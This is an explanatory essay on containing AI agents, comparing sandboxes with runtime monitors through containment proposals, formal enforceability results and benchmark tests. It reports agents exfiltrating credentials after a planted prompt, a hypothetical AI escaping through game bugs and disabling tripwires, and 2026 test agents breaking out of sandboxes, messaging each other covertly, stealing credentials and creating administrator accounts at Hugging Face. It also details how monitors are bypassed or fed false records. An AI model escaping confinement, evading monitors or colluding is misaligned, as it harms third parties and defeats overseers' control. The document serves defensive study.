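The second is to close the network by default. When Anthropic did this in Claude Code's sandbox and let the agent write freely within its workspace, permission requests fell by 84%. Isolation can give an agent more freedom because mistakes inside the boundary matter less.

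The third is to keep credentials narrow and short-lived. Cowork leaves the user's passwords outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a token that lasts for one session, has fewer permissions than the user's own account, and can be revoked separately. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* goes further by having a separate program hold the secrets, so the agent never has them.

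These measures are basic, but companies often neglect them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four weaknesses that recurred in six months of security tests: missing access controls, tools that let an agent run any code, no limits on outgoing traffic, and secrets stored in plain text.

One of Anthropic's own exercises shows how isolation can work better than a monitor that judges intent. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a judge that compared the action with the user's request would have detected no mismatch. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have helped. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a rule-based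 monitor like Tether, which tracks where secret data goes, might also have blocked the upload. The exercise is therefore better evidence against judging intent than against monitors in general.

### Channels and their uses

A channel is any route between an agent and something outside it, such as a folder, a tool or a network address. A sandbox fixes in advance which channels exist, while a monitor checks each use of a channel.

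Let c be the channel that an action uses, x what the agent sends through it, and h the record of earlier actions. The sandbox has a fixed set S of open channels, and the monitor has a decision rule M:

Sandbox: allow the action if c is in S

Monitor: allow the action if M(c, x, h) = "yes"

The sandbox's decision doesn't depend on x or h, so it must allow everything that goes through a channel or nothing.

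Suppose a company uses the assistant only to answer customers' emails. It runs the assistant in a sandbox, a separate virtual machine with no connection to the bank and no copy of the payroll. If someone plants an instruction to transfer money, the assistant can't carry it out. But to do its job, the assistant needs access to the customer files and must be able to send email over the internet to anyone who writes in. The sandbox would therefore let it send a customer either a shipping notice or another customer's passport number, because both go to the same mail server with the same credentials.

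The company can still narrow the channel, for example by giving the assistant only the file of the customer it is answering. If the company has 20,000 customers, a planted instruction could then expose one file at a time instead of all 20,000, and nobody has to judge the text of an email. But something outside the agent must identify which customer has written, and the passport number in that one file can still go to the wrong person. If the assistant also has to search the web, the company must open another channel, and even a request to read a page sends some text to whoever runs the site.

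The sandbox for Anthropic's Cowork let the agent contact only approved internet domains. The list included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs in order to work. That service also accepts file uploads to other customers' accounts. An outside researcher reported that planted instructions could make the agent send a user's files to an attacker's account. The sandbox let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

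Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers. It also added a proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session's token. The proxy is a small rule-based monitor, which Anthropic needed because it couldn't close off access to the service entirely.

Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork. The isolation that contained the agent also kept the security software out, and administrators can only retrieve logs afterwards. A company that wants both a sealed sandbox and a monitor has to decide early what evidence the monitor will get from inside the sandbox.

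### Containers and tripwires

Isolation has a longer history in AI safety as a way to test systems that might be dangerous. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in most kinds of thinking. Developers would have to test such a system to find out whether it was safe, but the test itself could be dangerous.

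In one thought experiment, a very capable AI learns to play *Super Mario Brothers*, and its only goal is a high score. It treats bugs in the game as part of its world. Human players have already used such bugs to skip levels and run their own code inside the game. The AI might do the same, then find more bugs in the computer that runs the game and gain access to a server. It could do this without any hostility towards people, because each escape raises its score.

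Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that cuts off the internet, protects the logs from the AI, keeps tests from influencing one another, lets developers repeat a test exactly, and restores the hardware to a clean state afterwards. Disconnecting the computer from all networks, known as air-gapping, achieves only the first of these goals. An air-gapped AI could still tamper with the results used to judge whether it is safe.

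The container should also make tripwires reliable. A tripwire is a check that shuts the AI down at a sign of trouble. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested tripwires for very capable AI, but Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, point out that an AI in full control of its hardware might remove them, or study them and learn what to avoid. Boundaries inside the container could prevent both by putting the tripwires where the AI can't read or change them.

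Since a monitor has to be tamper-proof, as Anderson required, even someone who mainly trusts monitors has a good reason to start with isolation.

Babcock and colleagues distinguished semantic tripwires from technical ones. Semantic tripwires examine the content of the AI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive the developers. Technical tripwires examine how the AI runs, including whether it has changed its own program. They recommended starting with technical tripwires, because nobody yet knew how an AGI would represent its plans. They also warned that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seem to raise false alarms.

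They sort containment by its cost and inconvenience. Light containment, such as a virtual machine or a firewall, is cheap and convenient. Medium containment adds modest costs, such as special hardware or outside supervisors who practise with drills. Heavy containment might let the AI answer only a few yes-or-no questions. They doubt that researchers in a competitive field would accept heavy containment, and an email assistant would be useless under it.

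They also regarded containment as temporary, a way to test an AI until developers could give it more dependable safety properties. One reason for their caution was that every major sandbox product they looked up in a public database of security flaws had had a critical flaw within the previous two years.

Anthropic's more recent experience with its own products is somewhat better. The widely used isolation software worked, and the failures were in parts the company had written itself, such as the proxy that filtered Cowork's traffic. This fits the idea that software becomes more dependable after many people have attacked it. But the agents were mostly doing ordinary work, whereas Babcock and colleagues were worried about an AI that is better than people at finding flaws.

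### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a much stronger container for AI models that might be malicious. The container is a kind of hypervisor, which is software that runs virtual machines and controls their access to the hardware. The paper describes a design but reports no implementation, so nobody has measured its speed, its cost or how well it would contain a model.

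An ordinary processor runs the hypervisor and the software inside the virtual machine on the same cores, the units that carry out instructions. Both leave traces in shared parts such as caches, and the software can sometimes use these traces to learn about the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues don't want the model to learn anything about its container, so they run the model and the hypervisor on separate, dedicated cores. Each group of cores has its own memory, and no wire leads from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory.

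A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its contents, erase its caches or turn it off. It can also stop a running model from creating new program code, which should prevent the model from rewriting itself.

The model can't use a network card, a disk or even a graphics processor directly. It has to go through a port, a controlled channel that the hypervisor grants for one particular device. A request takes the following steps:

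- The model writes the request into a small area of memory that it shares with the hypervisor.
- It sends a signal to a hypervisor core. The hardware limits how often it can do this, so the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.
- The hypervisor examines the request and, if it looks reasonable, passes it to the device.
- The hypervisor puts the result into the shared memory and signals the model.

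This would provide complete mediation in hardware, because the model would have no other way to reach a device. The hypervisor would also be simpler than usual, since it wouldn't have to share cores or memory among many programs. Mickens and colleagues think developers should prove mathematically that the hypervisor is correct.

Guillotine still needs a definition of "reasonable", which it leaves to a misbehaviour detector that the design treats as a black box. The hypervisor supplies the detector with observations, such as the model's inputs, outputs and internal state, and Guillotine enforces the detector's decision. Mickens and colleagues mention several possible detectors, including filters for suspicious prompts and methods that interrupt the model when certain patterns appear in its internal calculations, but they don't choose one.

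The detector is part of Guillotine's trusted computing base, so the guarantee depends on the detector's accuracy. If the assistant ran on Guillotine, every email would pass through a port and the model could not bypass the check. But if the detector failed to recognise the woman with the biopsy, the hypervisor would still send the email.

Once a verdict arrives, Guillotine can respond at one of six isolation levels.

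| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal checks |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more |
| 3. Severed | The model loses all its ports but keeps running, so people can examine it |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables |
| 5. Decapitation | The same, but the switches damage the cables, so people must replace them |
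| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the machines |

The physical levels are there in case the software and the chips both fail. A model that has taken over the hypervisor still can't send data through a disconnected cable.

The hypervisor can move the model to a stricter isolation level on its own, but never to a looser one. Seven administrators at a separate console can move it in either direction. Three of them can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five. If a model deceives four administrators, they still cannot loosen its isolation, and the other three can tighten it. However, the same rule means that three mistaken administrators could destroy a data centre.

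Guillotine also fails closed. The hypervisor and the console regularly send each other a signal, and if either stops receiving it, the system goes offline. The same happens if the hypervisor detects an error in its own operation.

### Did sandboxes fail in 2026, or only bad ones?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. People disagree about what these incidents mean for isolation.

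TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that many sandboxes are poorly built, lacking ordinary protections such as separate privileges, and that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* supports this view, reporting that none of the agents the security company uses for simulated attacks has escaped from its seven layers of controls. This is encouraging, but CrowdStrike is a vendor reporting on its own tests.

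James Mickens, who co-designed Guillotine, thinks the mechanisms themselves need to be stronger. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, he says security researchers had been warned about such escapes for some time. He finds the companies' explanations plausible but impossible to verify, because the public knows too little about what happened.

The TechRadar piece tries to make the disagreement more precise with the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring system published in March 2026. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host computer, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. The last column of the table applies the scale to an assistant's network access.

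| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The assistant can contact any address |
| 1 | The agent's cooperation | A setting names a proxy, but programs can ignore it |
| 2 | Software that the agent can't bypass from inside, but an operator can reconfigure | All traffic has to pass through a proxy |
| 3 | The operating system's kernel, with no way to undo it | The kernel refuses all connections except one to the mail server |
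| 4 | The resource doesn't exist in the sandbox | The virtual machine has no network device |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how fine-grained the layer's control is. In georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy*, 1 means an on-off switch, 2 a list of what is allowed or forbidden, and 3 a separate policy for each resource. A machine with no network device, for example, has the highest possible strength, but it blocks good emails along with bad ones.

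The taxonomy also has rules for particular threats. For example, a sandbox counts as protected against data theft only if its files, network and credentials all score at least 2.

TechRadar then tries to score OpenAI's sandbox from the public accounts. The network gets a 2 because the only permitted exit was a proxy, which had a previously unknown flaw. Credentials get a 0 or 1 because stolen credentials helped the agents move through Hugging Face's systems, though this may reflect Hugging Face's security more than OpenAI's sandbox. Control over actions also gets a 0 or 1 because OpenAI had removed guardrails to measure what its models could do. OpenAI had published too little to justify a score for files or computing resources.

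A network score of 2 partly supports both sides. Stronger designs existed, so a better sandbox might well have contained the agents. But a score of 4 would have meant no network exit at all, and somebody had included one, presumably because the tests needed it. An agent that has to communicate can't have the strongest network isolation. Because there were few other controls on the agents' actions, a single flaw in the proxy mattered far more than it would have with a monitor behind it.

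The scores need checking because the project rated nearly all of its 26 products from their documentation instead of hands-on tests. The taxonomy also doesn't cover what happens after a sandbox fails, such as how quickly somebody can stop the agent or replace stolen credentials.

### NVIDIA's Sentry

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced a commercial system that, like Guillotine, keeps the guard on separate hardware. In *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, NVIDIA (2026) writes that the controls in the recent incidents were insufficient and that agents need independent ones. The platform combines the open-source software OpenShell with a watchdog called Sentry.

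OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, it permits nothing until the operator's policies grant access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* adds that a supervisor program checks each sandbox's outgoing requests against the policy. OpenShell is therefore both a sandbox and a rule-based monitor.

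Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a machine's data traffic, while the agent runs on the main processor. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, this separation is meant to keep Sentry working even if an agent leaves its sandbox or the main operating system is compromised. Sentry examines the traffic between agents, models and outside services, and can take an agent's identity and permissions into account. If it detects a violation, it can block access or cut off the agent's communication.

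Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes one of NVIDIA's server designs, in which the BlueField-4 sits between the agent and its model. This is a useful place for a monitor because an agent that can't reach its model can't decide what to do next. But a program the agent has already started might keep running unless Sentry or OpenShell stops it too.

In its October post *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry contains threats within milliseconds. A fast response helps only if Sentry recognises the violation, and the operator's policies define what counts as one. Operators can add trained models to look for unusual behaviour, but Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether the system can reliably detect everything it should. Gulf News likewise describes Sentry as a way to enforce boundaries that people have already set,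 not as protection against every harmful action.

Sentry is optional and needs supported hardware, so a company that installs only OpenShell doesn't get the separate processor. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that a reference architecture with both parts became available in October, and that the banks BBVA and Santander are exploring it.

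## Which harms can a rule state?

NVIDIA's Sentry may be able to cut off an agent within milliseconds, but only for a violation that someone has defined in advance. What a rule-based monitor can prevent therefore depends on which harms people can define in a form that a program can check. Computer scientists studied part of this question long before AI agents existed and have proved some exact results.

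### Bad prefixes

A policy can be treated as a set P that contains every sequence of actions it allows. The sequences may be infinite, because nobody knows in advance when an agent will stop. A bad prefix is a finite sequence that no later action can put right, since every continuation of it lies outside P. P is a safety property if every forbidden sequence starts with a bad prefix:

If x is not in P, then for some n, no sequence that begins x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is in P.

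The assistant's daily cap is a safety property. A payment that takes the plumber's total over the cap completes a bad prefix, and no later action changes the fact that the assistant overspent. The rule on revocation is also a safety property, because the first email after a revocation violates it.

No finite record can prove a violation of the rule "The assistant eventually answers every customer," because an assistant that has ignored a customer for a month might still answer tomorrow. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a liveness property, meaning that any finite sequence of events can still be continued in a way that satisfies it.

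"Safety" is a technical term here, and whether a policy is a safety property has little to do with how much harm it prevents. A pointless ban on sending emails on Tuesdays is a safety property, but a requirement that the assistant eventually pass on a report of a gas leak is not.

### Monitors that watch and halt

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The proof uses three facts about what the monitor can know:

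- It sees only one run of the program, so the policy must be one that each run passes or fails by itself.
- It can't see the future, and the run may end at any moment. It therefore can't let a violation through in the hope that a later step will repair it.
- If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

The first condition excludes some leaks of information. Suppose strangers ask the assistant about various people, and it replies "I can't help with that" if the person is a customer and "We have no record of her" if not. The first reply looks harmless by itself, but it reveals that the person is a customer because the assistant would have answered differently if she weren't. A monitor that sees only one run can't compare the two replies.

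The monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter policy. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This policy is a safety property, but it also blocks every harmless message the program sends after reading a file.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the assistant must warn customers within an hour of a data leak. A violation is easy to recognise once the hour is over, but the monitor can't stop time from passing, and halting the assistant only makes the warning less likely. Schneider points out that the problem disappears if the limit is a number of program steps, because the monitor can prevent further steps.

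### Holding actions back

Some monitors can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses "edit automata", which can suppress an action and insert it again later. Such a monitor holds back the program's actions while the program runs as if they had taken effect, then releases them all once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

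Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, provided that doing nothing is valid and a program can decide whether any finite sequence of actions is valid. An infinite sequence satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. Renewal properties include every safety property and some properties that are not safety properties.

A monitor can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" if a single confirmation covers all earlier payments. It could hold a payment of 200 to the plumber and one of 80 to an electrician, then release both when the user confirms. If the user never confirms, no money leaves the account. But if each payment needs its own confirmation, new payments might keep arriving before the user has confirmed the old ones, so there might never be a moment when every payment so far has been confirmed. Ligatti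 and colleagues show the same difficulty with a program that must close every resource it opens.

They also concede that a monitor can't hold back an email if the program needs the recipient's reply to continue. Many of an agent's most useful actions also produce a response that the program needs for its next step.

### What a gate can enforce

Ray therefore studied a monitor, which he calls a gate, that must decide on each action before it takes effect and can't hold it for later. He requires the gate to be sound, meaning that the actions that take effect never contain a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never changes or refuses anything if all of the agent's proposals comply with the policy.

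Ray proved that a gate can satisfy both demands exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory lets it recognise bad prefixes. The memory in his model can hold a finite set of states, a few values, and counters such as a running total for each recipient.

These conditions are sufficient. The gate records the actions it allows and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix, so the record never contains one. An agent that complies never proposes such an action, so the gate never interferes with it.

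The policy must be a safety property. Suppose it isn't. Then some forbidden sequence x has no bad prefix, so every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of some permitted sequence. Let the agent propose x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. At each step t, a fully compliant agent could also have proposed the actions up to and including xₜ, so transparency requires the gate to allow xₜ. The gate therefore allows the whole of x, which the policy forbids, and this contradicts soundness.

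A sound and transparent gate lets a finite sequence through unchanged exactly when the sequence contains no bad prefix. It must therefore have enough memory to tell sequences that contain a bad prefix from those that don't.

Ray's counterexample is the policy that every payment is eventually confirmed. When the assistant asks to pay the plumber, the gate has to allow or refuse the payment immediately. If it refuses, it may block an assistant that would have obtained the confirmation next. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. Letting the gate choose at random or substitute another action doesn't help.

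The company can often avoid the problem by changing the rule. "No payment before the user confirms it" is a safety property, and so is "no second payment until the user has confirmed the first", which limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment. Many rules that require something to happen eventually can be usefully replaced by a safety property like these. This doesn't work when the harm comes from doing nothing, because a gate that refuses a bad email still can't make the assistant write a good one.

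### Rules that nobody can check in advance

Before installing a policy, a company should be able to check whether the policy can ever block an action. Otherwise, a faulty rule might never apply, and people would trust a protection that doesn't exist.

Ray proved that if a policy language is too powerful, no program can determine for every policy whether it will ever refuse an action. Two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero make a language too powerful, because two such counters are known to be enough to simulate any computer program. Someone could therefore write a policy that simulates a program and refuses an action only if the program halts. A tool that could always tell whether a policy ever refuses an action could also tell whether any program ever halts, which is impossible. The monitor could still enforce the policy, because it only has to follow the rules one step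 at a time.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which the check is always possible. Its counters only go up, rules compare each counter with fixed numbers and never with another counter, and each recipient's record is independent of the others. This makes the problem finite:

- With a cap of 500 in whole units, every total above 500 has the same consequence. The checker needs to consider only 502 cases, namely the totals from 0 to 500 and "more than 500".
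- Since recipients don't affect one another, a cap that can be broken at all can be broken with one recipient. The checker can ignore the rest.

The check may take a long time for a complicated policy, but the memory it needs stays manageable. The restricted language covers spending caps, quotas, a ban on sending after revocation, and a requirement to log in before access. A daily cap also needs a trusted clock to label each payment with its date. Each day then gets its own counter, so no counter ever has to go down.

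Small changes can take a rule outside this language. Letting refunds free up part of the cap requires a counter that can fall, and "Never pay a supplier more than it has invoiced" requires comparing two counters. A monitor could enforce both rules, but Ray's method no longer guarantees that anyone can check them in advance.

### Three harms that the assistant's rules miss

Ray lets a rule depend on yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Does this email contain personal data?" The theorem guarantees that the gate follows the rule given those answers, not that the answers are correct. If the answer is wrongly "no" for an email about the biopsy of the woman in flat 12, the gate will follow its policy and send the email. The trade-off between a judge's misses and false blocks therefore applies to rules that depend on such answers.

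Adding rules about what personal data looks like may not help when the harm depends on meaning. *AgentTrust* (2026) tested adding rules for threats to agents more generally. The researchers started with a system that had 170 rules and wrote more while looking at examples from their development data. The new rules didn't improve detection at all in the categories where the harm depended on meaning. Harmful and harmless cases used the same words, so a pattern that matched one also matched the other. This is good evidence that such cases exist, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary office work.

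The cap doesn't prevent the second harm, even though the monitor can read every number needed to enforce it. The cap limits each recipient to 500 a day, so an attacker with ten accounts can receive 5,000 without breaking it. The company can add a cap on total daily payments, which is also a safety property and easy to check. But if the company sometimes pays forty suppliers 500 each in one day, that cap has to be at least 20,000, and on a quiet day an attacker could take most of that. To detect the attack, the monitor would need evidence that all ten accounts belong to the same person, and no payment request contains that information.

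A series of permitted steps can also cause harm. Suppose the assistant is allowed, as part of its ordinary work, to read customer files, save summaries in a shared folder, and give contractors access to shared folders. If it does these things in that order, a contractor can read the customers' data.

A rule can cover this case despite Ray's theorem, because the sequence is finite and a monitor that remembers the earlier steps can refuse the last one. But somebody has to foresee the combination. With 20 kinds of action there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible five-step sequences, too many for anyone to review one by one.

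Rules about where data came from can cover many combinations at once, as Tether's labels do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, whose rules can refer to the whole chain of events that led to an action, including events in other agents. Such a rule might cover a case where one assistant writes the summary and another shares the folder. Someone must still mark the customer files as sensitive and decide who may see them. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no current system reliably bridges the gap at scale between checking single actions and keeping a whole task safe.

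### A test on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how well a few general rules work on existing benchmarks in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They used recorded runs rather than running agents themselves. They translated the tool calls into a standard list of events and gave the list to MonPoly, an existing program that checks rules about what must have happened earlier.

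Each of the five rules required prior approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, paying money, sending data out, or operating or configuring a device.

Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, and the main results concern its runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a series of innocent-looking calls leads to a harmful one. R-Judge contains labelled records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour.

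| Recorded runs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| AgentDojo, banking only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel only | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | No harmless runs to test |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

Kekatos and colleagues do not report precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, only about 2% of alarms would be correct at the AgentDojo rates. Kekatos and colleagues consider the five rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking.

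The false alarms occur because none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so a rule that requires approval for payments flags every payment. In the banking tasks, both attackers and honest users want the agent to pay people, so the rule can't distinguish the attackers' payments from the users'.

MonPoly probably missed attacks on STAC because of gaps in the rules, not a bug in the monitor. Two other monitoring programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 attacks. The other 136 attacks ended in an action outside the five categories, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry. Schneider warned about such gaps in 2000. A ban on sending works only if somebody has identified every way to send, including the obscure ones.

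In about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm is in the text, and the rules can catch these cases only through the action that sends it. R-Judge has even more such cases, including bad advice and misinformation, which explains the low detection rate on R-Judge.

A rule that used more of the history did better. It flagged only payments to someone who had not appeared earlier as a party to a transaction. On the banking runs, it flagged 24% of harmless runs, compared with 44% for a rule that flagged every payment, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs. But when Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. It cannot add any, because every payment it flags is also flagged by the old rule.

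However, the improved rule relied on a record of known payees that came partly from text outsiders could write. When the researchers added a single misleading line to the runs that the rule had flagged, it stopped flagging 94% of the banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients lost 99% of its detections. The false information went straight into the monitor's records, so the attack worked without having to fool a model.

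The repaired rule counts a payee as known only if a lookup the agent actually made returned the name. The same misleading lines then had no effect, and the rule flagged as many attacks as before and no more harmless runs. It would still fail if an attacker could forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers lookups.

Without the misleading lines, the weak rule and the repaired one gave identical results, so a company that tests its monitor only on ordinary runs can't tell which rule it has. The same concern applies to the assistant's approved list and to its record of what the user has confirmed.

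As in Tether's tests, no agent could react to a refusal. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. A real monitor might have prevented these attacks, or the agent might have tried something else.

### Forbid by default and keep the task narrow

People who favour rules can accept most of this and reply that nobody has to define harm, because the company can define the agent's work and forbid everything else. Schneider's result supports this strategy, since a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces any weaker policy that the stricter one implies.

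For example, the assistant could answer customers only with a template that has fields for an order number and a delivery date. The monitor would check that both belong to the customer who wrote in. It would not need a definition of personal data, because the template has no field for a biopsy result. Restricting payments to registered suppliers would likewise stop an attacker with ten new accounts.

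Some domains already have written procedures that suit this approach. *Soteria* (2026) turns airline cancellation and shop return policies into formal rules. A language model drafts the rules from the written policy and the tool descriptions, and the researchers write some by hand when cases are missing. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a model to draft rules and another step to criticise them. On MedAgentBench, a benchmark for medical agents, these rules covered substantially more of the written specification than earlier hand-coded rules. A rule can cover part of a specification and still misstate it, so a company would still need someone to check that each rule means what the original sentence meant.

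Rules may also interfere with useful work less than people expect. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates made an agent more successful by stopping mistakes that would have ruined the task.

The main drawback of rules is that they limit an agent's flexibility. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), developers today can give an agent a fixed set of tools, which is easy to control but limits how the agent can combine actions, or let it write its own programs. An agent that writes programs can do far more, but its sandbox controls only broad matters such as access to files and the network. The paper proposes that agents write their programs in a language whose type system checks how a program may use each piece of data and rejects programs that break the policy. This would let rules cover a wider range of work, but somebody would still have to express the policy in types.

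Rules also need updating as agents gain new tools. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds policies fixed before deployment in 8 of the 13 research papers and 11 of the 14 commercial policy layers it reviews. If such a policy forbids everything unlisted, the agent can't use a new tool until someone writes a rule for it. The review also finds that ordinary users can usually state their wishes only in plain language, which the model itself is supposed to obey. Developers write the rules that a separate program enforces.

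An assistant limited to templates can't do some jobs, such as calming an angry customer or negotiating with a supplier. Supporters of rules can leave such work to people, or let the assistant write a draft that a person sends. Supporters of learned monitors would reply that this gives up much of the reason for having an agent.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Nobody can settle this disagreement by argument, because it depends on how much useful work consists of tasks whose limits people can write down. One piece of evidence is Sistla and colleagues' estimate that over a fifth of their benchmark runs needed a monitor that understands content, but it concerns software tasks and rules written for a general coding agent.

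A better test would start with a random sample of the tasks that several companies want agents to do. Policy writers would see half the sample and have a fixed number of hours to write rules that forbid everything else. Live agents would then attempt the other half under three conditions: without a monitor, with the rules alone, and with the rules plus a trained judge. In some runs, attackers who had read the rules would plant instructions.

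The agents would have to see each refusal, since Ray found that refusals change what an agent does next. The runs would also need a user who can approve actions along the way. Kekatos and colleagues looked for explicit permission before the agent made a change, and found it in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, where the simulated customer takes part throughout. They found it before the harmful step in only 0.6% of STAC's attacks. They suggest combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

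The most important results would be the share of tasks that agents completed without a violation under the rules alone, and the hours people spent writing the rules and updating them over several months as the tools changed. If adding a judge barely changed that share, companies would have little reason to accept a judge's errors. If a judge raised it a lot, the difference would show how much work depends on trained judgement, and the runs with attackers would show how much protection the judge adds in return for its errors.

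## Can the monitor stay out of the agent's reach?

A perfect rule is useless if the agent can switch it off. Suppose the company has written the assistant's daily payment cap correctly. The cap still fails if the assistant can raise it, erase the running total, or pay through some other program. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof therefore contains several demands:

- The agent has no route to the outside that avoids the monitor.
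- The agent can't write to the monitor's code, rules or records.
- The agent has no credentials that it could use to change the monitor.
- The monitor doesn't depend on software that the agent can alter.
- Nobody can steer the monitor's decisions through the text it reads.

Each demand needs its own protection, because an agent has to defeat only one of them. In 2026, agents got past several organisations' controls, so these demands can be compared with real events.

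### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI explains in its technical report that its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted for many sandboxes. They used previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet, where they found exposed credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

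The agents also used the package service to contact one another. OpenAI let researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

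Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. So the agents pushed hardest against the boundary when they had no permitted way to succeed. A monitor that refuses an action can also leave an agent with no permitted way to succeed.

OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, so no monitor judged each action before it took effect. OpenAI did have network controls and a security tool that raised alerts. On 27 June, before the attack, this tool detected a scan of the internal network. Staff traced the scan to the test and found that agents were passing messages through the package service, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI now thinks that some of these early signals could have led to a faster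 response.

### Routes around the monitor

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service. The sandbox lacked complete mediation because the controls didn't cover every route.

An agent can indirectly reach whatever its permitted services can reach. Suppose the company sends all of the assistant's transfers through a gateway that holds the assistant's only bank password. The accounting software has its own connection to the bank, and every night it pays the bills in a shared folder. If the assistant can save files in that folder, it can cause a payment without requesting a transfer. The payment would bypass the monitor at the gateway and look to the bank like an ordinary payment from the accounts department.

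Researchers at the security company Pillar Security found related weaknesses in popular coding tools in 2026. In SC Media, the company's chief executive, Ziv Karliner, describes seven case studies in which the intended boundary failed when restricted agents interacted with trusted software outside their sandboxes. Such software can do things the agent can't, so it becomes dangerous if it acts on the agent's output without checking it. Karliner has a commercial interest in the subject, but he is right that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on what the agent produces.

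For payments, the company can put the monitor between all of its software and the bank, so that it checks every payment, whichever program requested it. But the company still has to find every such connection to the outside, and a new program can add one without anyone considering that the agent could use it.

As part of its response, OpenAI removed these sandboxes' access to the package service. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines, though the second layer helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. OpenAI has also added controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

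### Credentials

The agents also gained control of the package service, which was supposed to confine them. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credential for ordinary use of the service. A flaw in the service let agents exchange this credential for an administrator's, and they then created their own administrator accounts. OpenAI's staff removed 22 such accounts on 20 July.

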